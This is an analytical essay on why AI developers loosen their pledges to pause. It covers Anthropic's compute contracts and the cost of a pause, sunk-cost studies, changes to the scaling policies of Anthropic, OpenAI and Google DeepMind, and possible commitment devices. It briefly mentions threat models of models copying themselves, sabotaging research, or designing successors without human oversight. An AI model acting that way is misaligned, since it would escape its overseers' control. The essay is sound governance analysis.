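Anthropic's contracts have grown quickly. In 2023, the year of its first safety policy, Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in the company, and it spent much of that on their cloud services. A confidential draft of its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling them shares, put its infrastructure spending at $518 billion or more over a decade. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported in September that about 80 per cent of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A New York Times tally in October reached $807 billion, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that it included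 spending that depends on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. The $900.9 billion runs to 2045. These totals cover different periods and kinds of deal, so they don't measure month-to-month growth.

The terms of the commitments matter more than their total. The amounts below come from the prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*, except Broadcom's, which comes from the September draft. CNA reported most of the terms from the same draft.

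| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic stop paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | No. If it uses less than agreed, it pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No. Similar terms, until 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely not, except after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, from 2027, with 90 days' notice |

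The first four rows add up to about $437 billion, almost half of the total commitments. On the terms reported, Anthropic has to pay for the computing power but doesn't have to train models with it. The SpaceX contract is the most flexible, but that flexibility would help little in a short pause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) gives a price of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a three-month pause, it would still pay about $9.3 billion before the contract ended, and then lose the chips.

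At least one financing deal penalises slow growth. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes an agreement under which Anthropic may cover some lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt that can be converted into shares. The interest rate is 9 per cent but rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would add about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85 per cent of the market price, diluting existing shareholders. A pause long enough to hold back revenue could trigger both the higher rate and the discounted conversion.

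Other large figures are plans. Anthropic is expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power this year and aims to double that next year, but this aim creates no debt. OpenAI's figures mix debts and plans more thoroughly. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That total included both firm contracts, such as $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and looser agreements. OpenAI's best-known project, Stargate, is a $500 billion plan whose costs it expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so outsiders can't separate its debts from its plans as they can for Anthropic.

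### A three-month pause

Anthropic's published figures allow a rough estimate of what it would cost the company to pause development of new models for three months while still selling its existing ones.

A quarter of the $70.7 billion due this year is $17.7 billion. Anthropic's other running costs were about $7.7 billion in the third quarter. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. If revenue kept growing by that much each month, Anthropic would take in about $25.3 billion over three months, compared with $20.3 billion if the pause stopped all growth.

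Suppose also that half of the computing power goes to research, so a pause frees $8.8 billion worth. Anthropic could move half of that to customers and half to safety work. The last column below assumes that each dollar's worth of computing power moved to customers brings in a dollar of revenue.

| Three months, $ billion | Continue | Pause, research chips idle | Pause, chips moved |
|---|---|---|---|
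| Revenue | 25.3 | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| Computing payments | 17.7 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Other costs | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Balance | −0.1 | −5.1 | −0.7 |

The assumption that each dollar spent on computing earns a dollar looks cautious, because in the third quarter Anthropic earned about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on all its computing, including research. The company also says a shortage of chips is the main limit on future demand. But new customers may pay less than existing ones, and some may wait for a rival's newer model.

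The other half of the freed chips would give safety researchers about nine times their current computing power, if they now receive the 6 per cent that Anthropic reported for a sample week in July. They might not be able to use it all, since the draft prospectus, as described in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, says that safety research also competes with model development for skilled researchers.

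Anthropic could easily afford the three months, even with the research chips idle. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit lines at the end of September, and its share sales in November raised about $105 billion more. The $5.1 billion shortfall is about 2 per cent of the total.

The larger cost of a pause would come after it ends. If the pause leaves annualised revenue $30 billion lower than it would have been, and growth then resumes at the old pace, Anthropic earns $7.5 billion less in every later quarter. Over the first year the pause would cost about $27 billion, though most of that would be forgone income rather than bills Anthropic couldn't pay. October's growth may also have been unusually fast because it followed a new model.

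An indefinite stop would be much harder to pay for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that about half of the commitments fall before the end of 2030, which works out to about $116 billion a year after the first year. Even if revenue held at $81 billion, Anthropic would use up nearly all its reserves by the end of 2030. Revenue would probably fall, because many customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*.

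Under the contracts, a company could pause for a few months, but a lasting stop would endanger it. A pause also becomes harder to afford each year, because the payments grow and the company can meet them only if its revenue grows too. OpenAI probably has less room to pause than Anthropic, because its losses deepened in the second quarter while Anthropic made a small operating profit.

### Persisting to justify the past

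Leaders may also continue because stopping would mean admitting they were wrong. Staw (1976) tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* by asking 240 business students to play a financial executive at an invented company. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while the rest learned that someone else had chosen. Staw told some students in each group that the chosen division had since done well, and others that it had done badly. He then asked them all to split another $20 million between the divisions.

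Students whose own choice of division had gone badly gave that division $13.1 million on average. The other three groups gave it between $8.4 million and $9.2 million. Researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment. Staw argued that people put in more money to prove that their first decision had been sound.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) tested whether people are more likely to continue with something they have already spent money on. One question described an airline that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. 41 of 48 people would have spent the last million to finish it. When the question mentioned no earlier spending, only 10 of 60 would have put a million into such a plane. In a field experiment, the researchers gave some buyers of theatre season tickets a surprise discount.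 Buyers who paid the full $15 went to an average of 4.1 of the first five plays, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount. The difference faded in the second half of the season.

Later work supports a smaller effect than the airline answers suggest. The airline that had spent $9 million was also 90 per cent finished, and when Conlon and Garland (1993) varied money spent and progress made separately in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, progress explained people's willingness to go on. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, Friedman and colleagues (2007) had people play a computer game in which they paid to reach islands and dug for treasure. Players stayed only slightly and erratically longer on islands that had cost more to reach. A large replication project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014), confirmed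 a modest effect, with people more willing to sit through a freezing football match if they had paid for the ticket.

The evidence on responsibility is stronger, and some of it comes from real companies. In *Escalation at the Credit Window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed, but not after their outside directors changed. Staw's account predicts this pattern, though new managers may have had other reasons to clear out old loans, such as making their own later results look better.

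This may not apply to AI developers. Staw's students escalated only after failure, whereas Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so its leaders have no bad investment to excuse. They might instead feel a need to defend their decision to build dangerous technology in order to make it safer, if evidence emerged that they can't. If the bank results carry over, people who made that decision would be slower than newcomers to act on such evidence. At Anthropic the same people are likely to stay in charge. The seven founders together hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters and lapses only some time after fewer than three of them remain, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

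### What a listed company has to lose

That arrangement also protects the founders from new shareholders who might object to a pause. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and raised about $79.4 billion, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut* reports. It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to business partners.

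Shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but the share price still affects the founders. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stakes at nearly $150 billion at the sale price. The company will also need investors again. Analysts at Goldman Sachs, which helped lead the sale, don't expect Anthropic to generate more cash than it uses over a full year until 2030. A low share price would therefore make its contracts harder to finance.

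The price depends heavily on expected growth, since $1.5 trillion is more than 18 times annualised revenue. If a pause led investors to cut that value by 1 per cent, owners would lose $15 billion, three times the cash shortfall in the three-month example.

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). It also discloses one such delay. The earlier draft said Anthropic needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the final document as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

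These warnings are weaker evidence of intent than they look, because companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, as the IPO specialist Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warnings may also make a pause easier, because shareholders who bought after reading them can hardly complain that they weren't warned.

According to the prospectus, Anthropic also risks losses by continuing, since damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure. If a disaster halved the company's value, its owners would lose $750 billion, so each extra percentage point of risk costs them an expected $7.5 billion. On these figures, a three-month pause that removed four points of risk would be worth $30 billion to the owners, more than the $27 billion it would cost in the first year, provided the share price held.

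Some evidence suggests that companies with more to lose take more care. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, found that American banks with more market power were less likely to default. But a bank can keep a secure market position without growing, whereas much of Anthropic's value rests on expected growth. If the company doubles in value because investors expect more from continuing, G may double along with D. In the worked example, G − D would then rise from 45 to 90, making the pledge harder to keep.

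Two features of D also limit how much a higher valuation can help. First, shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so the public bears any harm beyond that. Second, Anthropic's shareholders would lose money from a disaster at a rival even if Anthropic had paused. The prospectus, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

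## How the written pledges changed between 2023 and 2026

If pause pledges weaken because developers gain more and more from continuing, face close rivals and have already committed money, we should expect developers to loosen the wording as their models approach the threshold for pausing. Anyone can check this by comparing the dated versions of each company's policy. A developer can loosen a pledge by moving the threshold further away or by promising to do less on reaching it.

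### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted protections into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place in time. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop.

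This version had no threshold for AI research. The closest was a threshold for models able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024, version 2.0 added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic added it because such AI might bring advances too rapid for the company to assess the risks.

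That addition tightened the policy, but Anthropic loosened other parts on the same day. It turned the self-copying threshold into a "checkpoint", which would trigger more testing but not stronger protections, because Anthropic had come to think that models reaching the threshold wouldn't need them. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late, and argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests.

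The most important loosening widened an exception so that Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent protections, even without an emergency. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to regulate. It made this change when Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so its models were far from automating research.

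In March 2025 Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate the pace of scaling. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It said that capabilities don't fall into neat steps. That is probably true, but the promise had required the company to decide how it would recognise a threshold before the answer had consequences for it.

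Two months later, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company first applied ASL-3 protections that same month, so it eased the standard just as it had to meet it. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft added little risk, and that the danger from a model able to do AI research was sabotage by the model itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protections.

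By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to show that its models were below even the lower level. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but wrote that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgements than it would like. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Employees know the work best, but their employer would bear the consequences if they said yes.

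Anthropic did go further than its policy required. When it released the previous model, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 even though it judged the model to be below the threshold.

### Version 3.0

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It dropped the promise to pause whenever its protections lagged behind its models. It also moved its future security requirements, including protection against theft by foreign states, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

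Anthropic also merged the two AI research thresholds, keeping roughly the upper one. A model would now reach the threshold if it could "compress" two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year. The company dropped the lower threshold, which was based on the work of an entry-level researcher. It also dropped the duty to publish an "affirmative case" at that threshold, explaining how it had reduced the risk from its models to an acceptable level. Anthropic had found it increasingly difficult to show that its models had not yet triggered this duty.

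In return, the company took on new publishing duties. Every three to six months, it must issue a Risk Report covering all its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk. It must also maintain a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. It kept the protections already in place.

Under the old policy, Anthropic did not have to pause if rivals were careless, so the pause was always conditional in principle. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

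Because of the new starting point, poor evidence about rivals now favours continuing, whereas it used to favour pausing. Suppose Anthropic can't tell how well a close rival protects its models. Under the 2025 text, it would have had no good grounds for invoking the exception, so it would have had to keep its promise. Under the 2026 text, it may continue because it lacks the strong evidence that would oblige it to match the rival.

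Anthropic said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. The company added that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It quoted a RAND report's description of the strictest level of security as "currently not possible".

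Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

### Redefining the threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its AI research threshold twice since February. In April it clarified that the doubling in the threshold referred to the overall pace of AI progress, not its researchers' productivity. Anthropic says on its website that the April edits left the substance of the policy much the same, but in the change log it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

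In July Anthropic added the rule that a steady pace of progress doesn't count, reasoning that the trend might continue if other factors kept cancelling out the help from AI. The threshold was supposed to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize".

By July the baseline had changed too. In February Anthropic compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. The July text sets the threshold at double the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI. This baseline is probably higher, because the fastest stretch of a period can't be slower than the period's average. Suppose models' scores rose by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and by 13 a year in the fastest stretch. The February threshold would be 20 points a year and the July threshold 26, so a company gaining 24 would have crossed only the February one.

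This may have mattered in practice. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9 times, comparing the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was already faster in that period than the 2018–2024 average, as the arrival of reasoning models suggests, then it may have more than doubled under the February definition, though nobody outside the company has the data to check.

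The July version took effect on July 8. METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by a week after that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, set out the new definition and concluded that the company had not reached the threshold. When METR's study came out in November, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said that, from her reading of the study and the policy, the threshold looked already crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz).

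Zinner compared Anthropic's stock-market filings and found that they changed just as quickly. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

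The company probably did not redefine its threshold to avoid ever crossing it, since it announced the crossing four months later. However, the announcement had little downside for the company.

Anthropic's next policy changes may be stricter. Amodei said that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models and that no incident had prompted this, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. UA.News reports that Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. A revised policy could include a limit of this kind.

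### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its first promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, long before anyone could automate AI research. The company worried that a late race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would leave no time for safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that shared its values and came close to building such AI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI itself would judge whether the other project was careful enough.

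OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models from Low to Critical on several dangers. One was autonomy, where a model would rate Critical if it could do AI research entirely by itself. The framework's example was a model that, without help, found and confirmed a way to double computing efficiency. OpenAI pledged not to develop a model further if it still rated Critical after safeguards.

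In the April 2025 version, OpenAI made AI self-improvement a category of its own. It defined the High level as help equivalent to giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career research engineer. The signs of Critical were now a superhuman researcher or a sustained fivefold speed-up. Both are probably harder to reach than a single autonomous discovery, so OpenAI seems to have raised its upper threshold. It kept the promise to halt at that threshold but added the clause about careless rivals. The next day it released o3, which it had judged to be below High.

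OpenAI's 2018 charter treated a rival's success as a reason for OpenAI to stop, but the 2025 clause allows it to relax its own requirements if a rival is careless. The two could coexist, since the charter concerns careful rivals and the clause careless ones, but a developer that judges its own rivals can choose which one applies.

Google DeepMind lowered its upper threshold for AI research but weakened what it pledged to do if a model approached it. In May 2024 the threshold was the ability to automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. In February 2025 the company changed this to the ability to automate the work of any one AI team at comparable cost, which a model should reach sooner. In 2024 it had said that if a model set off its early warnings before protections were ready, it would pause development or release or bring in further checks. In 2025 it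 said that its response might include a pause.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind tightened its response again by extending its safety reviews to large-scale use of advanced research models inside the company. It judged that its models in 2025 had not reached either of its levels for AI research.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the most detailed defence of Anthropic's rewrite. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He makes roughly four arguments.

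He argues that Anthropic never bound itself as tightly as people thought. It could always revise the policy, and the text warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never among his main goals for these policies. He wanted them to push companies to work on safety, give lawmakers tested practices to copy and build agreement about the risks.

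Karnofsky also thinks that promising to pause unilaterally was a bad idea from the start. Many people understood the old policy to require protection against theft by foreign states once models reached its upper thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought reasonably likely within two years. Karnofsky sees no way to put that protection in place so quickly without stopping development, possibly for years. Some rivals would treat such a pause as an opportunity. He also expects that the public would see Anthropic as deluded, because the company could probably show only that the risk wasn't clearly low.

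Karnofsky's strongest argument is about honesty. If Anthropic had declared that a model was over an upper threshold, its own policy would have required it to pause or slow down, at great cost to the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

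The worked example predicts this pressure. A developer that gains 35 by continuing will look for ways to continue, and the easiest is to decide that it hasn't reached the threshold. Anthropic's declaration in November gives Karnofsky some support, because the company announced on borderline evidence that it had crossed the threshold, less than nine months after removing the penalty. But Anthropic could instead have kept the penalty and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

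Karnofsky explains why Anthropic didn't wait to change its policy. It could have kept the old policy and invoked its exception for rivals when the time came, and he effectively admits that this would not obviously have been the wrong call. He rejected it because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and because other companies would have learned that such promises last only until they become inconvenient. He thought a change at the last moment would have looked even worse, and that this moment might come fairly soon.

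Critics answer that Anthropic has broken trust. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, included the rewrite in a list of the company's actions that he thought were at odds with its stated mission. Amodei replied with a list of things Anthropic had done for safety at its own expense, such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz discusses both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He accepts that the actions Amodei listed were costly, but he also finds some of Anthropic's conduct deeply disappointing and thinks that a company can be the best available and still not good enough.

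The complaint about trust has some force even if Karnofsky is right about the text. A company benefits from a pledge according to what people think it has promised, so anyone who relied on this one gave Anthropic something in return for the promise as they understood it. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, but Anthropic issued two more versions of the old policy that spring, and the later one still opened with the "public commitment". Karnofsky was one adviser among many and the board had decided nothing, but outsiders could not have known that the commitment was in doubt.

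Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but later accepted it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and invoked the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Pausing would have put the company behind, and invoking the exception would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk to what rivals were already doing. They therefore prefer dropping the promise as the honest course. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought little was lost.

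Their case for honesty assumes that Anthropic wouldn't have kept its promise, as critics of voluntary pledges had long argued. And Anthropic had more than three options. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have made unconditional promises that would be easy to keep, such as spending a minimum amount on its safety goals or requiring the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level. It could also have promised a short pause, within its lead. They particularly regret losing the strong signal that a company sends when it stops work because it thinks the danger is serious. A published report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect.

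### Which explanations fit the changes

A developer may change a pledge because its plan was time-inconsistent, or it may have learned something, never meant the pledge, lost its nerve, or come under new leaders. Sometimes the pledge's condition isn't met. The table lists the changes most directly related to stopping.

| Change | How near the models were | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: wider exception for rivals | Far | Time inconsistency, or a correction of a clause that was too narrow |
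| Google DeepMind, February 2025: a hold becomes one possible response | Far | Public evidence can't separate them |
| OpenAI, April 2025: requirements may fall if a rival lacks safeguards | Below High | Time inconsistency, new information or new decision-makers |
| Anthropic, February 2026: promise to pause dropped | Lower threshold hard to rule out | Time inconsistency, or a plan that its makers now think was always wrong |
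| Anthropic, April and July 2026: threshold redefined | Possibly at the threshold | New information about measurement, or time inconsistency |
| Anthropic, November 2026: threshold met, no duty to delay | At the threshold by its own account | Condition not met, but the condition dates from February |

Weakness of will does not explain any of these changes well. Anthropic debated its rewrite for a year, and nobody there has called it a lapse the company regrets.

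New leadership doesn't explain Anthropic's changes either. Amodei has run the company throughout, and someone who had helped invent such policies led the loosening of this one. That explanation is more plausible at OpenAI, where several senior safety researchers left between the 2023 and 2025 versions of its policy.

Anthropic seems to have learned how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. This could justify rewriting the threshold several times, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the pause. Anthropic could have paused when test results were unclear, much as it applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without being sure that its models needed them.

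Anthropic's other reasons can't account for the change, because it already knew of them. METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, described the danger that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and recommended an exception for that case. RAND published its report on security in May 2024, and Anthropic then kept the promise to pause in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that he was mainly correcting flaws in the design.

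That leaves time inconsistency, insincerity and Karnofsky's own explanation, which is that the promise was a mistake. The timing fits time inconsistency, because Anthropic already had the policy's benefits and would keep them, while the burden of pausing still lay ahead. Anthropic's list of what the policy achieved in its first two and a half years includes similar frameworks at other companies and laws in California, New York and the European Union that drew on the same principles. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that followed.

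But Karnofsky's explanation predicts the same timing, since people usually discover a design flaw by using the design. The explanations differ on what Anthropic's leaders thought in 2023. If they believed that an unconditional promise was best and that they would keep it, the plan was time-inconsistent. If they never expected to pause alone, the promise was closer to insincere, at least as most people understood it. If they hadn't thought it through, Karnofsky is right to call it a mistake. Outsiders can't tell which is true without internal documents from that year.

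The best reading of Anthropic's policy is that it didn't require a delay in November, because the promise to delay applied only if Anthropic had a clear lead, and OpenAI was close behind. But Anthropic had added that condition only nine months earlier, and its reasons for doing so are disputed.

The dates of the changes are also less informative than they look. A developer loses less by revising a promise early than by breaking it late, as Karnofsky's worry about the last possible moment implies. Suppose the developer in the worked example would lose 10 by breaking its pledge at the threshold and 4 by rewriting it a year earlier. If it already expects to continue, rewriting early leaves it better off by 6. So a developer with a time-inconsistent pledge may loosen it well before the threshold, which is also when an honest developer would correct a mistake.

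The record is too short to support more than a weak inference. Developers changed their pledges to pause four times between 2024 and early 2026, and loosened them each time. If loosening and tightening were equally likely, all four changes would be loosenings one time in 16. But the changes were not independent, because companies copied one another's frameworks and faced the same political climate. Three of them came when models were still far from automating research, so they fit a general loosening as competition grew about as well as they fit a temptation to loosen pledges as automated research gets closer. Two of the four were made by Anthropic, which publishes more about its reasons than the others do and so gives its critics more material.

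## What could bind a developer to its pledge

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could all loosen their pledges because each company writes its own and can amend it. A developer that wanted outsiders to rely on its pledge would need a commitment device, an arrangement that makes the pledge harder or impossible to break. The device has to increase what the developer would lose by breaking the pledge (B), reduce what it would gain by continuing (G), or give the decision to someone who weighs these losses and gains differently.

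### Three remedies from economics

Economists worked out most of the remedies for time inconsistency while studying inflation. A government promises stable prices, and unions and employers agree wages on that basis. The government is then tempted to let prices rise a little, because this lowers real wages and firms hire more people for a while. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages from the start, so prices rise without the extra hiring.

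Kydland and Prescott recommended a simple, fixed rule, so that everyone could see when the government departed from it. They wanted the rule to be slow to change except in an emergency, and suggested, for instance, that new rules take effect only after two years. Anthropic's amendments can take effect on the day it publishes them. It dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and declared in November that it had reached its AI research threshold. If its amendments had taken even a year to come into force, the old promise would still have applied in November, along with its exception for careless rivals.

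In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, because such a person would resist the temptation without needing a rule. In the worked example, the developer counted only 15 of the 300 in harm that continuing would do to the world. With G at 60 and B at 10, a decision-maker who counted 50 or more would pause, so he would need to give public harm only a sixth of the weight he gives the company's profit. Rogoff also found that the banker shouldn't care only about prices, because he would then do too little when a sudden shock put people out of work. Similarly, a decision-maker who saw no value in AI would never let the developer resume.

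In 1992, Susanne Lohmann added an escape clause that lets the government overrule the central banker but makes it lose something by doing so. The government wouldn't accept that loss over an ordinary economic disturbance, but it would in a severe one. The banker knows this, and in a severe disturbance gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled.

A pause pledge could have a similar clause. Suppose the developer may override its pledge by paying a fee of 50, on top of the 10 it loses in trust. Continuing is normally worth only 35 to it, so it doesn't pay. If a hostile state then prepares to release a dangerous system that the developer's next model could help defend against, G rises to 165 and continuing is worth 140, so the developer pays the fee. A lower fee would let it respond to smaller surprises but would make the pledge less firm.

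This remedy suits inflation better than AI. Economic shocks pass, whereas G may keep rising, so a fee that only an emergency would justify this year could be worth paying in an ordinary month two years from now. A sales boom also raises G, as an emergency does. And in Lohmann's design the government overrules the central bank, while a developer would be overruling itself. The escape clauses that developers have written require little more than an announcement.

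### How large a penalty would have to be

In the example, a developer that breaks its pledge still gains 35 overall, so an extra penalty of 35 is just enough to stop it. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will collect the penalty, the penalty has to be 70.

The relevant value of G is its value on the day of the decision, not on the day the developer agreed to the penalty. In the table, G doubles repeatedly while the developer's own risk stays at 15 and its loss of trust stays at 10.

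| Gain from continuing | Extra penalty needed | Penalty as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 58% |
| 120 | 95 | 79% |
| 240 | 215 | 90% |
| 480 | 455 | 95% |

A developer that agreed to a penalty of 35 when G was 60 can pay it when G is 120 and still be 60 better off than if it had paused. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the same difficulty between countries, in the context of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If AI makes the economy grow very fast, Patell and Guest write, sums that look very large today might seem trivial later. A country with bad intentions could therefore accept the penalty, wait until it had the advantage, and then pay.

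A penalty set as a percentage of the gain works for longer than a fixed sum, but even a 90 per cent penalty fails once G passes 250. Only a penalty equal to the whole gain works for every value of G, and no court could measure that gain reliably. A penalty paid in the developer's own shares might come close to matching it, because the shares' value rises with what investors expect the company to earn. The earlier estimate put the first-year cost of a three-month pause at about $27 billion for Anthropic, or 1.8 per cent of the $1.5 trillion valuation at which it sold shares. If that valuation doubled, a penalty of 1.8 per cent of its shares would double in value too.

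### Contracts

A developer could take on such a penalty by contract. Alaga and Schuett note in *Coordinated pausing* that developers may face contractual liability if they break legally binding commitments to test their models for dangerous abilities. The same would hold for a binding commitment to pause. But a contract needs another party with a reason to enforce it, and an investor would be a poor choice because it also gains when the developer continues.

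Making a charity the recipient isn't much better. If the developer must pay a charity 45 to continue, continuing is worth 35 − 45 = −10, so the developer would pause and the charity would get nothing. But the developer can instead offer the charity 20 to cancel the contract. The charity gains 20, the developer keeps 15, and training goes ahead. So the other party has to care about the danger as well as the money. American courts also generally refuse to enforce a sum that they regard as a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, and a charity loses little when a company trains a model.

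A contract can instead give an outsider the power to stop the developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues see this as an intermediate step between developers publishing their own decisions and governments passing laws. They compare it to the rules that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices move past a preset level, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. A cloud provider could agree to suspend training when an independent evaluator reports that a model has passed the threshold. This would avoid the problem of a growing G, since the developer could not continue however much it wanted to. But the provider would lose business by enforcing the contract, and two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, Google and Amazon, are also its investors.

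### Boards and trustees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose stated in its charter. This helps directors defend a pause to shareholders, but it doesn't require them to pause, and members of the public can't sue them for continuing. The company can also change the stated purpose, and it has already done so, though the change seems harmless. Willison (2026) found that the purpose in the 2021 charter was AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

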